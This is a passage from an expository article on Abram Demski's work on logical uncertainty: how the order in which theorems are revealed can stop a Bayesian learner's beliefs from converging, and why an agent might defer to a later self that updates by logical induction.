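In the follow-up post he adds that nobody yet knew whether there was any order under which beliefs would converge. For learners who condition on the theorems themselves, a program can produce such an order. The proof, which is new here, adapts the earlier method for steering every belief at once and makes the same assumption, that the prior gives positive probability to every sentence PA doesn't refute.

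To work towards a completion, the prover goes through a list of all sentences, provisionally accepts each one, and corrects its choices whenever it finds a contradiction. As in the earlier construction of this kind, each choice changes only finitely many times.

At stage n, the prover calculates the weight w as the truthful teacher did, but from its current first n+1 choices. If w is zero, PA refutes some of those choices, and the prover will find the contradiction. It then pushes for the first choice, then for the first two together, and so on up to the first n, each time until the weight against them is at most w/2ⁿ. It reveals the next theorem only after all these pushes. A later choice may change, but the prover always secures the earlier ones first, so the change can't undo them, and belief in every sentence converges to 0 or 1.

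This is a bad way to search for proofs. If the list begins with "PA is inconsistent", the prover accepts that sentence at once and never finds a contradiction, so the learner's belief in it converges to 1. A good order therefore has to do more than make the learner's beliefs converge.

A more promising principle is to learn from failed searches as well as successful ones. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* suggests that a long, unsuccessful attempt to prove a sentence should make it less likely. Suppose a learner gives t a probability of 1/2, and thinks that if t is true, there is a 60% chance that it has a proof of under a million characters. The learner checks every possible proof of that length and finds none that proves t. Its probability for t should then fall to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A learner who kept track of failures would have some protection against a lopsided search. If it had spent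 a year looking for implausible consequences of x and found hardly any, that would count in favour of x. Demski's construction doesn't include such updates. He thought that one could probably add them, but that showing that the result is computable would take more work.

### More computing power than the teacher

Demski also hoped to show that "successful trolls need more processing power than their targets". A learner could then ensure that its beliefs converged by giving more processing power to its probabilities than to its theorem-prover. He thought such a result was unlikely when he proposed it, and the simple teacher in his follow-up post makes it seem even less likely.

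A learner that conditions on the theorems themselves can't protect itself even by doing far more computing each day than the teacher. The argument for this is short and also new here. The teacher has no deadline, so it can do a few steps of its calculation each day and repeat an old theorem until it has worked out which new one to reveal. Repeats don't change the learner's beliefs, so those beliefs go through the same swings as before, only more slowly.

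### Why condition on proofs at all?

Demski had a reason for not switching to another kind of update. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* begins with a puzzle about a nearly infallible predictor who computes the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is 1, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit, and gives each value a probability of 1/2, expects to gain $4,950 by being someone who would pay. Someone who knows the digit is 0 refuses. The first person therefore doesn't want to leave the decision to a later self who has proved more theorems.

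Demski's answer was to choose plans in advance, using a prior that already contained the right response to every proof. He thought that an agent that updated in any other way would want to modify itself. He therefore wanted a prior that respects GLS, so that conditioning on "PA proves t" would make the agent believe t. The trolling theorem then showed that this kind of self-consistency conflicts with stable beliefs.

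He later found two faults in his own reasoning. The first was that a real agent observes its theorem-prover reporting a proof of t, not the abstract fact that PA proves t, and it can imagine such a report when no proof exists. GLS doesn't let the agent infer from the report that a proof exists, so the agent would have to trust its own prover in a special way that doesn't automatically extend to other provers. Treating all provers alike had been one of the main attractions of the approach.

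The second fault was that he had confused two ways of approving of one's future beliefs. An agent might require that its later beliefs equal its present conditional probabilities given the proofs it will have seen. Or it might only defer to its later self, so that if it learns its later self will give φ a probability of 0.8, it gives φ that probability now. Deferring is enough for the agent to agree with its later self's plans. It implies the first, stricter requirement only if the agent knows exactly how its later self will respond to each proof. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics usually can't know that, because the later calculations may be too complicated to predict.

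An agent can therefore hand its decisions to a later self that doesn't update by conditioning. Demski suggests that the prior could contain almost nothing beyond this trust in a good method of responding to proofs. If that method is logical induction, the agent's beliefs converge whatever order the theorems are revealed in, although different orders may lead to different limits.
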